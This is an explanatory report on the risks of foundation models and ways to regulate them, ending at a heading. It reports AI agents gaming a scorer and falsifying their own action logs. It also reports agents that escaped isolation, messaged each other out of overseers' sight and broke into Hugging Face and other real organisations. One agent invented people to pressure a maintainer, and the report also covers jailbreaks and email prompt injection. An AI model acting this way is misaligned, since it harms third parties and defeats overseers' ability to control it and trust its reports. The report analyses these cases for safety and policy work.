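# The risks of foundation models and the options for regulating them, compared with nuclear technology, biotechnology and the internet

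## What a foundation model is and why existing law fits it badly

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are foundation models, and so are many that generate pictures. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is an unfinished, common base on which other people build products, and a fault in the base can affect every product built on it.

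Product law usually starts from what a product is for. Regulators know the purpose of a car seat or a heart monitor, so they can decide how safe it has to be and who is responsible if it fails. A foundation model has no single purpose, so this approach fits it badly. Governments are now writing rules for foundation models, and the people designing them often borrow from how states handled nuclear technology, biotechnology and the internet.

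### From training to release

A foundation model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The developer's software hides part of a text, predicts the hidden part, compares the prediction with the original and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next prediction closer. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Google trained its 2018 model BERT to fill in blanks in the middle of sentences, and OpenAI trained its GPT models to predict the next word. Researchers call the method self-supervision because the right answers come from the text itself, so nobody has to label examples by hand. The cost of labelling had limited the size of training sets. Without that cost, developers could use far more data, on faster chips and with a network design, the Transformer, suited to running many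 calculations in parallel.

Nobody specifies in advance which skills this process will produce. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion weights, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, and could take on a new task from a written description alone. OpenAI had neither trained it to do this nor expected it. Bommasani and colleagues call this emergence. They also describe homogenization, the reliance of many products on a few models. The combination worried them because an industry was building on models whose abilities and faults nobody could list.

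After training, the developer or a customer adapts the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on a smaller, specialised set of data. Prompting steers the model with written instructions, without changing the weights. Engineers can also connect the model to tools such as a search engine, a program that runs code, or a mouse and keyboard. The result is an AI agent, which can carry out a series of actions with little supervision. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that better tools make the combination more capable even if the underlying model barely changes. A regulator who tests only the bare model therefore learns only part of what the finished product can do.

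A developer's control over a model also depends on how it releases the model. A developer that hosts its model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet, so it can watch for abuse, tighten the safeguards and cut off a customer. If it instead publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them, for instance by training away the model's refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a statement by experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, describes openness as a spectrum, since a developer may publish the weights but withhold the training data, or widen access in stages. It also cautions that a host that does not monitor its customers gives up much of the safety advantage that hosting offers in theory.

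### One model behind a tutor, a note-taker and a hacking tool

A foundation model reaches its users through a long chain of firms. Chip makers supply the processors, cloud companies rent out computing power, and data suppliers provide text and images. The developer trains the model. Other firms may then host it, fine-tune it and build it into an application, which a school or hospital buys and deploys. The chain ends with the user and sometimes also a person who is affected by the software but never uses it, such as a patient.

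Suppose a developer both hosts a model and publishes its weights. A tutoring company writes instructions that make the hosted model explain algebra to children. A software firm fine-tunes the model on clinical records and sells hospitals a tool that turns doctors' conversations into notes. A criminal downloads the weights, trains the model to stop refusing requests, and connects it to programs that probe company networks. It is harder to say which law covers the model itself than which covers each use: consumer protection and children's privacy law already apply to the tutor, medical confidentiality and malpractice law to the note-taking tool, and computer crime law to the intrusion.

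Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, trace the difficulty to regulators' focus over the previous decade on AI built for a single task, such as scoring job applicants. The developer of such a system knows how it will be used, often works with the buyer, and can test it on past cases with known outcomes that were kept out of the training data. Auditors can repeat the test. A foundation model can't be tested this way because it has no single task. Developers instead use benchmarks, which are sets of questions meant to measure general abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues consider the link between benchmark scores and performance in a real job quite weak. Fine-tuning and prompting weaken it further. The developer of the imaginary model could publish excellent scores and still know little about how the note-taker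 handles a mumbled prescription.

Suppose that the note-taker records ten times the intended dose and a patient is harmed. The hospital bought the tool, the software firm fine-tuned the model, and the developer trained it. Courts usually limit liability to harms that a defendant could foresee, and a developer that sells to everyone can foresee very few specific harms. Under the component-parts doctrine in American product law, a supplier is liable for an injury if the part itself was defective, if building it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in building it in. The rule depends on a court being able to distinguish the part from the product. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the court would have to work out who changed what and which change caused the wrong dose. Wang and colleagues expect this to make lawsuits longer and more expensive,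 though not impossible. The problem is probably milder for the tutoring company, which did not change the weights.

The European Union tries to settle the matter by giving each firm a role. Its AI Act separates the model from the AI system built on it and places duties on the provider of each. The Act's definition of a provider, as quoted by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, covers a firm that develops either one and markets it under its own name. The tutoring company would be the provider of a tutoring system, while the developer remained the provider of the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes the provider of a model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Hardly any fine-tuning comes near that. The developer must give the firms that build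 on its model a description of the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements and the sort of data that went into it. Developers of free and open-source models may be exempt from this duty unless the Commission classes the model as having systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. A hospital supplier that builds on free weights may therefore receive less information about the model than one that pays for access.

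None of this affects the criminal, who will not register as a provider. Wang and colleagues want regulators to aim mostly at uses and consequences. They argue that a tutor, a note-taker and a hacking tool share only technical properties such as the model's size, and that a rule about size does little for patients or schoolchildren. They would accept rules based on technical properties only where regulating uses is impractical, the risk is severe and plausible, and the benefit exceeds the harm. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at AI companies, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that rules for identifiable users in a few sensitive sectors will miss criminals and hostile states, so regulation has to begin while the developer is still building the model. Each side is partly right about the imaginary case. Medical law can reach the hospital, which is easy to find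 and has a licence to lose. But between the criminal and the chip factory, the developer may be the only party that a regulator can both find and hold to a standard of care.

### Four definitions

Any rule aimed at the developer needs a definition of the thing developed, and the four best-known ones differ more than their names suggest.

Bommasani and colleagues define a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks, regardless of how dangerous or large it is or whether it is sold. The definition covers both BERT, which Google was using in its search engine by 2021, and a model that can break into computers. This breadth suits a survey of the field, but a law that used the definition would apply to a very wide range of models.

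The EU's term is "general-purpose AI model", which is close to a phrase the Stanford group rejected because it hides the fact that such models are unfinished. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*, the term covers models that show "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. It excludes models in research, development or prototyping that have not yet reached the market. Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the European Commission adds a rough indicator based on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) and the ability to generate language, images or video. A model's actual generality can override this indicator in either direction.

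"Frontier AI", as Anderljung and colleagues define it, is a much narrower category. It covers highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They chose the word "could" because they wanted developers to assess risks before anyone knows whether the danger is real. They excluded narrow models, even harmful ones, such as a drug-discovery system that researchers repurposed to look for poisons and that identified more than 40,000 candidate molecules. They reasoned that anyone who builds such a tool knows what it is for, so more targeted law can deal with it. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. In common usage, "frontier model" has since come to mean one of the most capable models of its time.

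President Biden's executive order of October 2023 turned a similar idea into something closer to a legal test by defining a "dual-use foundation model". According to the *Glossary* of NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, such a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of weights, and be useful across many contexts. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model with safeguards could still meet the definition, but one below the size threshold could not, however dangerous it was.

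ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that prefers case-by-case liability to rules made in advance, objected to the label "dual-use foundation model". It told the US standards agency NIST that almost any tool has both harmless and harmful uses, so the label singles out nothing and invites officials to presume harm. Encryption, for example, is designed to hide things from oversight. The complaint is partly unfair to the text of the order, which covered a model only if it performed well at dangerous tasks or was a short step from doing so. A merely conceivable misuse was not enough. ICLE had a better case about the name, since NTIA's glossary treated "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, even though NTIA admitted there that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities.

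President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. His order of June 2026 introduces another term, "covered frontier model", but does not define it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. According to the text in the Federal Register (2026), the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold with the help of a classified test of cyber abilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the unknowns.

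### Three regulatory difficulties, and how they look in 2026

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues named three problems that set the most capable models apart from other software. Their examples are now dated.

Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes seemed to appear suddenly. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. There is less dispute that people keep finding new abilities after release. Users discovered, for example, that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview identified thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier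 models* interprets the June executive order as a response to it and other powerful models. If that reading is right, the government commissioned its test after the capability had appeared, though this doesn't show that Anthropic was surprised. Agencies can now measure dangers they have already identified, but they still have difficulty with dangers they haven't thought to test for.

Misuse of a deployed model is hard to prevent. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get round the refusals, which is known as jailbreaking. Attackers can also hide instructions in material that the model will process. For example, an email that looks innocent to its recipient may contain text that causes an AI assistant to send out the recipient's private data. Whether an output is harmful also often depends on context that the developer never sees, since the same paragraph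 can be used in an office newsletter or a propaganda campaign. These difficulties appear to persist. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that Anthropic gives vetted partners early access to Mythos so that they can scan critical software for flaws. Anthropic would have less reason to choose its first users so carefully if it were fully confident in the model's refusals.

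Finally, capabilities spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Capabilities have spread through both leaks and imitation. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model, and about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had developed a model that outperformed it. In 2026 Anthropic warned that rivals could match Mythos within a year, perhaps without safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This forecast deserves some caution because it is a company's view of its competitors, but it is broadly consistent with the usual delay of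 one to two years given by Anderljung and colleagues. The spread of capabilities has not necessarily been harmful, however. In July 2024 Bateman and colleagues knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had released an open model that it clearly should have withheld, though they called this judgment tentative.

The available measures apply at different stages of a model's life. Before release, a government can require advance permission, which forbids an activity until an authority approves it. Developers can pause their work or commit to safety frameworks, which are written plans stating which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do about them. Access to the model's weights can also be restricted. During use, the law can require developers to disclose what they know, submit their claims to independent audit (which can also happen before release) and report incidents.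 An authority may have the power to stop a model, and the owners of banks and power grids can strengthen their defences against it. After harm, liability makes someone pay, immunity exempts them from paying, and insurance spreads the cost. International agreements can extend any of these measures across borders, to the extent that states can verify each other's compliance.

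## Misuse: what a model adds to an attacker's abilities

Whether any of these measures is worth its cost depends partly on how much a model adds to what people could already do. Long before chatbots, somebody who wanted to break into a company's network could search the web, buy criminal software or hire a specialist. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do something, compared with having only the tools already available. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to the risk that existed without it:

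marginal risk = P(harm with the model) − P(harm with existing tools)

Here P is the probability of a particular harm over a fixed period, such as a year. A model can provide a lot of uplift and still add little risk, because an attack requires more than ability. The attacker must intend harm, know how to cause it, obtain the materials and carry out the plan, and the defenders must fail to stop it. The probability that one person causes harm is therefore a product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the person has got past the earlier obstacles:

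P(harm) = P(intent) × P(knowledge) × P(materials) × P(execution) × P(defence fails)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person who already intends harm has a 20% chance of working out how to cause it, then a 10% chance of obtaining the materials, a 10% chance of carrying out the plan and a 50% chance of getting past the defenders. The probability of harm is 0.1%. If a model raises the chance of working out how from 20% to 60%, the probability of harm rises to 0.3%, so the uplift is threefold and the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. If the materials were ten times harder to get, the same uplift would add only 0.02 points. If the materials were no harder to get and the model also doubled the chance of carrying out the plan, the probability of harm would reach 0.6%.

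A regulator would then multiply the marginal risk by the number of people who might try, and weigh the result by how bad the harm is. An extra 0.2 points might be tolerable for credit-card fraud but not for a pandemic. Models can also help defenders, which may make the marginal risk negative.

Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, it becomes one of the "existing tools", so the next model adds less by comparison. Officials who compare each release only with the one before could approve ten in a row because each adds very little, even though together they add a lot to an attacker's abilities. Comparing every model with the tools available on a fixed date avoids this, but it attributes to a new model abilities that people would have had anyway. The moving baseline probably suits decisions about a single release, and the fixed one suits decisions about how much to spend on defences.

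### Biology

Measuring uplift properly means giving some people a model, withholding it from others and comparing the results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The study randomly assigned 77 to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have the internet only. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone attempted five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

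The trial's primary endpoint, chosen in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five people without (6.6%). Model users had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, most notably in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), where the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to a model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success.

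The trial does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one project. Of the five conditions, the trial tested only two, knowledge and execution, and it tested them under favourable circumstances.

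Tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn by doing and find hard to get from text, may explain why models that beat experts in written biology tests helped beginners so little. Some of the participants' answers fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and the model users' trust in their models fell during the study.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks and found another cause. One task included a design step, completed on a computer before any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 model users who reached this step as having passed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, put the number at 29, because the others had used the wrong materials or an unsuitable method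 in their last attempt. Twelve people then succeeded at the practical step, so the success rate there may have been as high as 41%. The models had frequently given wrong advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

This makes the trial less reassuring about current models, though it doesn't establish that those models would turn novices into competent virologists, since a beginner may not be able to put better advice into practice over eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

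Developers can't run an eight-week trial for every release, so they rely on quicker exercises and their own judgement. Anthropic's safety framework sets one threshold, CB-1, for serious help with known chemical and biological weapons, and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams worked on research problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with the help of an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours unaided. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new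 its ideas were.

thezvi agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have led to a different one. The complaint seems fair, since outsiders can't check a threshold if they don't know what would cross it. Anthropic has also changed the threshold along the way: Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. There is a weakness in the method as well. Participants who say that they could not have done a task without the model are guessing at the answer that a control group would have supplied.

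The trial and the CB-2 exercise also concern different people. Hong and colleagues studied beginners, whereas the misuse that Anthropic has reported came from professionals. In September 2026 the company said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian article based on reporting by The Guardian, reports five such cases and says that some of the users had found ways around the model's restrictions. It also notes that legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the researchers' intent is uncertain. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told The Guardian that AI amplifies existing expertise in the hands of such organisations, and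 a trial on novices provides very little evidence about that effect.

Sceptics argue mainly that materials and execution remain obstacles. In Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, which relays interviews by Australia's ABC, the security researcher Brendan Walker-Munro distinguishes having a recipe from being able to carry it out. The article puts the cost of equipment and materials at tens of thousands of dollars. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial gives their argument some support. Over half of the participants without a model learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. The sceptics' point about materials is stronger, partly because governments can act on it,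 for instance by requiring firms that make custom DNA to screen their customers.

### Cyberattacks

Hackers need hardly any physical materials, so they largely avoid the main obstacle to a biological attack. An AI agent can also carry out much of a cyberattack itself, so a tester can watch the execution directly.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps to control it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

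In May AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished it in 3 of 10. The later version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", that no model had solved before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that a developer can noticeably increase a model's abilities without releasing a new model. If a regulator had tested Mythos Preview only once, its result would have been out of date within weeks.

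The simulations are easier than real targets. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI explicitly directs it to attack. No defenders are watching, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business networks once somebody has given it access, but that the tests don't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. Small, weakly defended networks are common, so the result is a concern even if the model can't attack better-defended ones.

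AISI also estimates how fast this ability is growing. It measures the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete alone with an 80% success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI is cautious about this result, partly because only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, and it doesn't know whether the two models mark a new trend or a single jump.

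OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, a level that concerns harder targets. Under its safety framework, a model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September OpenAI had decided that it had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in expert-led assessments, and built working attacks from them.

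This is stronger evidence than a simulation without defenders, because the makers of these products have deliberately secured them. But a hardened browser has no staff to notice an intruder and respond, as an organisation may. OpenAI also made the assessment itself, and its incentives are mixed. The Critical rating obliged it to add safeguards and delayed parts of the release, but the rating also helps advertise the product as powerful.

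OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and reserved its most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. The released product therefore poses less marginal risk than the model's raw ability would imply. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not refuse the other 8.5%, so the protection depends on how often an attacker can try again before OpenAI notices, which is why the company also monitors accounts.

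Misuse has already happened outside the laboratory. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic said that the agent did most of the work and that people made a few important decisions. It also said that the agent sometimes overstated or invented findings, so the operators had to check its claims. The case shows that attackers are willing and able to use a model this way. It is weaker evidence of marginal risk, because a state-sponsored group could presumably have attacked some of those organisations with its own staff. The agent probably made the attacks faster and let the group handle more targets at once.

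In July 2026 AISI reported that open-weight models trailed the leading models in its cyber tests by less than in 2025, when the gap was six to ten months. It added that the smaller gap was no basis for predicting whether open-weight models would match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, an attacker could get similar help from a model that no company monitors, so restricting the hosted models would prevent less harm.

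Defenders benefit from the same abilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, who says that each round of work with Claude has left fewer and subtler flaws to find. This helps users of a product whose maker can find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to everyone. A hospital that runs old software and installs updates late gains less, and may end up less secure, because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was.

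### Persuasion

Persuasion is a different sort of ability, because it is lawful and most of its uses are harmless. The worry is that fraudsters, propagandists or a well-funded campaign could buy more persuasion than any human staff could supply. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether models persuade better than skilled people. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a human or a model.

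In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped to choose the topics, did paid research beforehand and competed for cash prizes. The models still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation on another subject, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

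The likely explanation is volume, since the models wrote messages more than five times as long as the debaters' and replied almost at once. When the researchers limited them to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. A dishonest user therefore loses little by having a model make things up, at least in a single conversation with a stranger.

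The effects faded. By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

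Hackenburg and colleagues raise most of the likely objections. The participants had signed up for paid surveys and chatted for a median of 14 minutes, which few people would do with an unsolicited political message. A propagandist must also reach an audience, and platforms can make that difficult. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than choosing a candidate or handing over one's savings. These are good reasons not to assume that the results would carry over to real elections. The fading of the effect is less reassuring for fraud, since a fraudster needs to convince a victim only until the money has gone. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

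### How far each kind of evidence lies from harm

The biology and persuasion studies randomly assigned people to measure what models add to human effort or how they compare with it, whereas AISI's simulations measured only what a model can do. To estimate marginal risk from those simulations, one would need to know how many people want to attack such networks but previously lacked the skill, which no test of a model can measure. An agent that completes 32 steps saves a skilled criminal group some time, but it adds much more to the abilities of a teenager who could not have completed five.

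The persuasion study came closest to the final outcome, because people changed their minds and gave away real money, but each change was small and the charity was a good cause. The cyber simulations cover much of an attack but leave out the initial entry and the defenders. The biology trial is the furthest from harm, as it consists of separate exercises in a supplied laboratory, so the evidence is weakest in the field where the worst outcome is by far the most severe. People most concerned about severity will want to act before a trial shows clear uplift, while those who want stronger evidence first will point out that the largest trial so far did not find any. More data would narrow this disagreement but probably not end it, because people also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof.

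In each field, sceptics point to an obstacle that the model does not remove: obtaining materials in biology, getting past active defenders in cybersecurity, and reaching an audience in persuasion. These obstacles are real, but they can change. Experts quoted by Zaobao worry that automated laboratories will reduce the skill that experiments require. AISI is building simulations with active defences, which will test the sceptics' main claim about hacking. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop an actor from trying to develop weapons with AI, and recommends combining limits on access, screening of ingredients, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. This combination affects several of the probabilities in the formula above, so if one safeguard fails, the others may still prevent harm.

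Timing is a problem for all of this research. The participants in the biology trial finished in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, by which time developers had replaced most of the models involved. AISI can test a model within weeks, but only by leaving out the people whose uplift the research is meant to measure. Studies with human participants are better, but a regulator that waits for them will always get results about an earlier generation of models.

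## Harm without a malicious user: loss of control and correlated failure

The formula for misuse begins with the probability that somebody intends harm, so it leaves out harm that nobody intends. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of companies that nobody had asked them to attack. Such cases involve no malicious user to deter, and the harm can come from a developer's own tests, before any customer has used the model.

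Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. It differs from misuse, in which the system does what its user wants. The state-sponsored group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 was misusing it, even though the agent carried out most of the operation. Loss of control also differs from an ordinary malfunction, in which a system does its assigned job badly. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a coding assistant that exposed a company's passwords over three weeks. The project's instructions directed it to a file for one access code, but the file also held passwords, and the assistant sent the whole file to an outside AI service in ten separate sessions. Because the assistant was following instructions, this was a leak and not a loss of control. It is harder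 to classify what the assistant did when a new copy of the project lacked the file. It retrieved all the computer's stored settings instead, which exposed more passwords.

The word "promptly" makes loss of control a matter of degree. An hour's delay might be tolerable with a coding assistant that leaks data but disastrous with an agent that operates a power grid. Some writers reserve "loss of control" for a permanent loss of human control over AI, and nothing in 2026 came close to that.

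The argument that loss of control could cause serious harm has four premises:

- The system is able to do serious harm.
- In some circumstances it is disposed to exceed its limits.
- It has the opportunity, for example through a connection to the internet.
- The people overseeing it fail to notice, or fail to stop it in time.

If all four are true of one system at once, serious harm becomes likely even though nobody wants it. The system doesn't need to be conscious or have ambitions of its own, because an agent that will break any rule to finish a routine task, such as a spreadsheet, already has the necessary disposition.

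### The Hugging Face incident

During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for which they spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. OpenAI did not pay them, but it agreed the questions with them and could remove confidential information.

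OpenAI traces the behaviour to May, and to training tasks unrelated to hacking. One agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it left a note requesting it in a shared store from which the agents fetched software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and an internal team had seen signs of both the messaging and the internet access.

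In late June agents took administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders linked the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic made the store stop working. OpenAI then found the takeover, took the store offline, blocked the flaw and resumed its tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that the agents had been communicating on any significant scale.

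A day later the agents were leaving each other messages again by a different method. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and had meant to isolate each one. About 1,200 joined the new message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible.

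The agents seem to have been trying to get a good score. Each ExploitGym task requires an agent to break into a program through a specified flaw and return a secret code as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible by mistake. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the codes without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper on the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each code. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and received full marks.

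Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions. The difference matters because an agent looking for an answer can stop once it has one. If Wijk and colleagues are right, these agents already had the answers and continued to attack so that they could deceive the scorer. The agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, although all those the investigators found were small and obvious trials.

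In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues read, agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway because it would help the group. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which suggested in July that the agents may not have regarded any of their actions as cheating. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

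### Incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were told to attack fictional targets and that they had no internet connection, but they did have one because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. In four runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

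AISI found similar behaviour in its own tests at the end of July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but a human reviewer refused. The agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents, and later agents found and used the accounts it had created.

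### Testing the premises

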